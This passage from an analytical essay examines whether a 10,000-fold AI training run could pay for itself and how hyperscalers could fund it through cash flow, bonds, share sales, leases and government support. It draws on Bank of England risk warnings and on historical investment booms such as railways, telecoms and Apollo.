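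How much AI has to save customers depends on what share of the savings developers can keep as revenue. If they keep half, $278 billion of revenue requires about $560 billion in savings. If competition leaves them a tenth, it requires $2.8 trillion, about 14% of the roughly $20 trillion that employers worldwide may be paying for work that people could do remotely. A 10,000× run could automate that much work and still be a poor investment for the company that paid for it.

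### Why a leader might still earn enough

So far, cheap models haven't stopped the leading companies from selling expensive ones. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, even though much cheaper alternatives were available throughout. The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, according to Tully.

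Paying more for a better model makes sense when mistakes cost more than tokens. For example, if a failed task costs $100 to fix, a model that costs $1 per task and fails 20% of the time costs an average of $21 per task, including repairs. A better model that costs $7 and fails 5% of the time averages $12, so the customer saves money by paying seven times the price. But if the cheaper model's failure rate falls to 10%, its average cost drops to $11 and the customer has a reason to switch. The developer of the better model can therefore charge a large premium, but only while its model stays well ahead.

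The chip shortage also keeps prices up, since a cheap model can't take many customers if there aren't enough chips to run it. This could end by 2030, because the spending needed for a 10,000× run would also greatly increase the supply of chips.

Sevilla and colleagues suggest some longer-lasting defences against competition. An industry with only a few sellers can often keep prices up, and a company may specialise, as Anthropic has in programming. Models that kept learning from each customer's work would be hard to replace, since a new supplier's model would have to learn that work from scratch. A very large training run might also protect a company, because few rivals could afford to match it, but DeepSeek's prices show that customers don't always need the largest model.

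Dario Amodei offers another answer, that a company can report a loss even when each of its models is profitable. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example of a company that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The company also spends $1 billion on the next model in 2024, so it reports an $800 million loss that year.

The example can be put more generally. If every model earns r times its training cost in the following year, and each costs k times as much as the one before, the company's result for each dollar of new training is

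r/k − 1

With Amodei's numbers, r is 2 and k is 10, so the company loses 80 cents per dollar. If training compute grows fourfold a year, spending has to grow about 2.9-fold and the company loses 31 cents per dollar. If spending grows only 1.5-fold, as in the later years of Vladimir Nesov's projection, the company earns 33 cents per dollar. A developer with r equal to 2 would therefore become profitable once its training budget grew by less than twofold a year, but that slower growth would also delay a 10,000× run.

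This example offers weak reassurance because it compares revenue with the cost of training and leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a 45% gross margin, $200 million of revenue leaves $90 million, slightly less than the first model cost to train. Slowing down may also be risky. Dubach argues that if developers stop spending on new models, open models will catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. Similarly, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI.

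So the payback depends more on one company holding a lead for most of a year at a decent margin than on finding a few hundred billion dollars of demand. Anthropic's results in 2026 make such a lead look achievable, but OpenAI's flat autumn and GPT-5's four months suggest that a company could pay for the world's largest run and still not lead for that long.

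## Where the capital could come from

The research firm TrendForce forecast in October that nine large cloud companies would make $957 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Five of the companies are American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). A cluster for a 10,000× run would cost $200 billion to $350 billion, or $67 billion to $117 billion a year if spread over three years. The annual cost would be 4% to 8% of the nine companies' forecast spending in 2027.

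Other forecasts for 2027 are lower, mostly because they count fewer companies. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects over $1 trillion from the five American companies and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) counts SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of CoreWeave. Earlier in the year, S&P expected the five American companies to reach $1 trillion only in 2029, according to *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026).

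Some of the extra money will pay for higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by about 92% in 2027 but shipments by only 36%, so the average server would cost about 41% more. Part of that increase is because newer servers are more powerful, but TrendForce also blames shortages, especially of memory. Spending would have to at least double each year to keep compute growing fourfold a year, and 60% growth is well short of that.

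### The cluster against one company's budget

For any one company, the cluster is a much bigger commitment. The table uses the companies' spending plans, collected in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and third-quarter cash flows reported by Wang Xinlin (2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure.

| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Cluster's yearly cost as a share of that | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
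|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 30% to 53% | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195 billion to $205 billion | 33% to 58% | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 39% to 69% | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | 48% to 83% | −$2.1 billion |

These shares will shrink as budgets grow. S&P expects Meta to spend over $225 billion in 2027, which would bring its share down to between 30% and 52%. But a cloud company also needs its new data centres for existing customers, so it can't easily give up a third or half of them for one project. If it built the cluster for a single developer, it would depend on that developer to keep paying the rent. The industry as a whole could absorb a $300 billion loss over a few years, but the same loss could cripple a single company that had borrowed the money.

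Sharing the cost among several companies would reduce that risk. A 2e29 FLOP run would probably have to span several campuses anyway, and different companies could own them.

### Cash flow

Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for data centres out of what their other businesses earned. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $34.9 billion, more than the $32.8 billion its operations brought in.

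Unusual items affected some of these figures. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the AI chips it has begun to sell. Microsoft looked healthier partly because it invested about $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion, after suppliers delivered some data-centre capacity late.

The squeeze will probably last, though. S&P expects all six hyperscalers it covers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). A cluster for a run in 2030 would need most of its money between 2027 and 2029. For much of that time, a company adding the cluster to its existing plans would have to raise outside money or use its savings. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*),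 which would pay for between a quarter and two-fifths of the cluster.

S&P's forecast also assumes that revenue growth will speed up from 2028 and that capital expenditure will grow more slowly. Scaling up to a 10,000× run could delay the recovery that lenders are counting on.

### Bonds

In December 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half of the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Borrowing has grown quickly since then. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued worldwide by companies that rating agencies consider fairly safe ("investment-grade").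 Including borrowing by chipmakers and data-centre operators, the total exceeds what the British government borrows.

If an owner financed a $300 billion cluster entirely with bonds over three years, it would issue $100 billion a year. That is less than 3% of the investment-grade market, but it is a third of what the hyperscalers together are borrowing in 2026. Investors usually limit how much they lend to one company or industry, so they might demand a higher interest rate long before the market as a whole ran out of money.

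Weaker borrowers already pay much more. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18% (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). If investors wanted an 18% return instead of 10%, a $300 billion cluster would have to earn $118 billion a year, up from $94 billion.

### Share sales

Selling shares is safer for the company, because it never has to pay the money back. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That would cover 23% to 40% of the cluster's cost. Anthropic gave up only about 5% of the company, and it sold the shares in a week when companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value.

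Even the largest share offering on record covers less than a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to pay by the end of 2030. Anthropic could sell more shares, but the price will depend on investor sentiment. Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to another Fortune article.

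Older companies are also turning to shareholders. Alphabet has announced a programme to issue $85 billion of shares, according to the Italian news agency Radiocor (2026). Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company after each sale, so they may object if they doubt the money will earn a good return. Meta's shares fell 7% after its third-quarter results, and Alphabet's fell 12.6%, its largest daily drop since it went public.

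### Leases, guarantees and money from suppliers

A company can also use a data centre that other investors have paid for. Meta has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, or about $8 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. On the same terms, the user of a $300 billion cluster would pay $60 billion upfront, and outside investors would provide the other $240 billion.

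The legal owner of such a project is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold it. The vehicle borrows money, builds the data centre and repays its lenders out of the rent. Lenders accept this because a rich tenant has signed a long lease. The tenant may also give a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the data centre is worth less than expected when the lease ends.

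These arrangements spread out the cost, but the tenant still owes the rent if its AI business fails. They also make it harder to see how much a company owes. Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) points out that published lease commitments depend on accounting rules that require a lot of judgement about the future. In October an S&P executive, Mark Habib, said hyperscalers might have more AI-related debt than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

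Suppliers can provide money too, and the financing then becomes circular. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer. The developer spends the money renting computers from a cloud company, which spends $7 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker and the cloud company together report $17 billion of revenue, although no customer outside these three companies has paid anything. Before counting the cost of making the chips, the chipmaker has $3 billion less cash than it started with, and it owns part of the developer.

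If the developer sells $15 billion of AI services to the public, the chipmaker has made a sensible early investment. If the services don't sell, the chipmaker's shares in the developer lose most of their value just as the developer stops ordering chips. The cloud company loses its tenant and may still have loans to repay. Each company's revenue looks like evidence that the others are healthy, but all of it depends on the same future customers.

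### Governments

Governments could lend money, guarantee loans from other lenders or buy computing power themselves. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories, which clusters of this size would need. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX was among the first investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025.

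A government guarantee could be worth more than a grant, because lenders would charge a lower interest rate on the whole debt. But taxpayers would bear the losses if the chips didn't earn enough to repay it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a US guarantee in November 2025. After the remark drew criticism, she said OpenAI wasn't asking for one. Governments are also less able to take on such risks than they used to be. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that public debt is still rising relative to GDP around the world, and that government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest in almost two decades.

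### What the Bank of England is worried about

In its November 2026 report, the Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth but calls the financing behind it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects AI companies to need even more outside money in 2027, from safe and risky bonds, private lenders and shareholders. It also thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for households, governments and other businesses.

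The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) says this includes issued debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit for other companies. The total measures what the hyperscalers might have to pay, and they will get useful equipment and services for much of it. Alphabet alone reports $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not started. If the Bank counts these in the same way, they make up more than a quarter of the total.

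Many of these promises could become hard to keep at the same time. If investors came to expect lower profits from AI, share prices would fall and new loans would cost more. A developer that relied on new funding might then stop paying for its data centres, and the vehicles that own them might miss payments to banks and private lenders. Any hyperscaler that had guaranteed those payments would have to make them when its own borrowing had become more expensive. It might cut its chip orders, which would hurt the suppliers that had invested in developers.

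The trouble could also reach investors who have nothing to do with AI. Some hedge funds buy shares with borrowed money, and the Bank warns that heavy losses could force large investors to sell other assets, including government bonds, to reduce their debts. Hedge funds have already made recent market swings larger by cutting their borrowing. But the Bank found that the effect on other markets had been limited so far, and it still considers the British financial system resilient.

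Money for a 10,000× run may still be available, but a developer would have to keep raising it for several years, and a fall in the market could stop the project halfway even if its own models were selling well. Lenders have already begun looking for ways to reduce their exposure to AI. Citigroup and JPMorgan have reportedly offered parts of their AI loan portfolios to other investors, according to Faisal.

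### How safe the borrowers look

In August, S&P judged that Alphabet and Microsoft were a long way from a downgrade because they have several profitable businesses, and that Amazon and Meta would come under pressure but could manage. It had cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, reports that bond investors were already treating Oracle's debt as closer to junk. Many funds can't hold bonds below investment grade, so another downgrade could raise Oracle's borrowing costs sharply.

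S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative at the end of October. It kept the rating at AA− but thinks Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to make money from AI, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). It expects Meta's debt to rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027, which would still be low for a large company. Even after a one-notch downgrade, Meta would remain a very safe borrower.

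The strongest companies could therefore borrow much more. Epoch AI notes that capital expenditure already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, but those profits are still growing. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that "we can fund this plan" and that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Third-quarter sales support his optimism. Revenue rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Together they took in about $110 billion, $39 billion more than a year earlier. Amazon and Google kept more than a third of their cloud revenue as operating profit. Spending by the 500 largest customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, rose almost sevenfold. Microsoft had $677 billion of unfilled orders, 73% more than a year before.

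The $39 billion increase comes to about $157 billion a year, while Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet will invest around $590 billion in 2026. That comparison is slightly unfair, because much of the new equipment isn't earning anything yet. But the sales figures also overstate demand for AI, because they include ordinary cloud services, Google's chip sales and payments from developers that are spending their investors' money. The sales are good evidence that customers want more computing now, but weaker evidence that they will want enough by 2030 to repay the lenders who financed it.

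### Railways, telecoms, Apollo and the Manhattan Project

Earlier building booms give some idea of how much a country can spend on one technology. The figures for the older projects are approximate.

| Project | Spending in the peak year, as a share of national GDP | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About 7% | Private shareholders |
| US telecoms, 2000 | A little over 1% | Shareholders, lenders and suppliers |
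| Manhattan Project, 1944 | About 0.4% | US government |
| Apollo, 1966 | About 0.4% | US government |
| AI data centres and equipment in the US, early 2026 | 1.4% | Mostly cloud companies |

US investment in AI has passed that of the telecoms boom but is far below the railway peak. Epoch AI puts worldwide AI spending at about 3% of US GDP, though that overstates the burden on the United States because other countries do some of the spending. At 7% of its GDP, the United States would spend about $2.3 trillion a year on AI.

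Leopold Aschenbrenner used the railways to argue that investment in AI could go much higher. Between 1841 and 1850, private investors in Britain put about 40% of a year's GDP into railways. The country's rail network roughly tripled in length in the second half of the decade, but many investors did badly. They had bought shares with a small deposit and a promise to pay the rest in instalments, which the companies demanded just as prices were falling. By 1850, railway shares had lost roughly two-thirds of their peak value. Today's purchase commitments could cause a similar problem, because companies made them in good times and must pay later.

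American railways relied more on bonds. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Its collapse set off a financial panic and a long depression. The Bank of England fears that financial trouble could spread in this way.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the closest match for today's circular deals. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent young network companies the money to buy their products. One of Lucent's customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001, and the much larger WorldCom followed in 2002. Demand for data kept growing, but not fast enough to save companies that had borrowed too much too early. Most of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused for years, until internet companies could buy or rent it cheaply.

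AI chips would be less useful after a crash than fibre or railway track, because they age much faster. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, and the rest goes on data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. A crash might still help surviving companies with cash, because they could buy chips, buildings and power connections for much less than they cost to install. A 10,000× run might then happen a few years late, with the original investors bearing much of the cost.

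The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that a government can pay for something this large. At its most expensive, a 10,000× cluster would take about 0.4% of US GDP a year, as much as either project did in its peak year. About nine-tenths of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories and producing material for the bombs, and most of the money for a giant training run would similarly go to chips and buildings. Neither project had to make a profit, but both depended on a rivalry that politicians thought justified the cost. Apollo's funding had already begun to fall before the first Moon landing in 1969, and NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. A government might pay for one giant run for similar reasons and then refuse to pay for a larger one.
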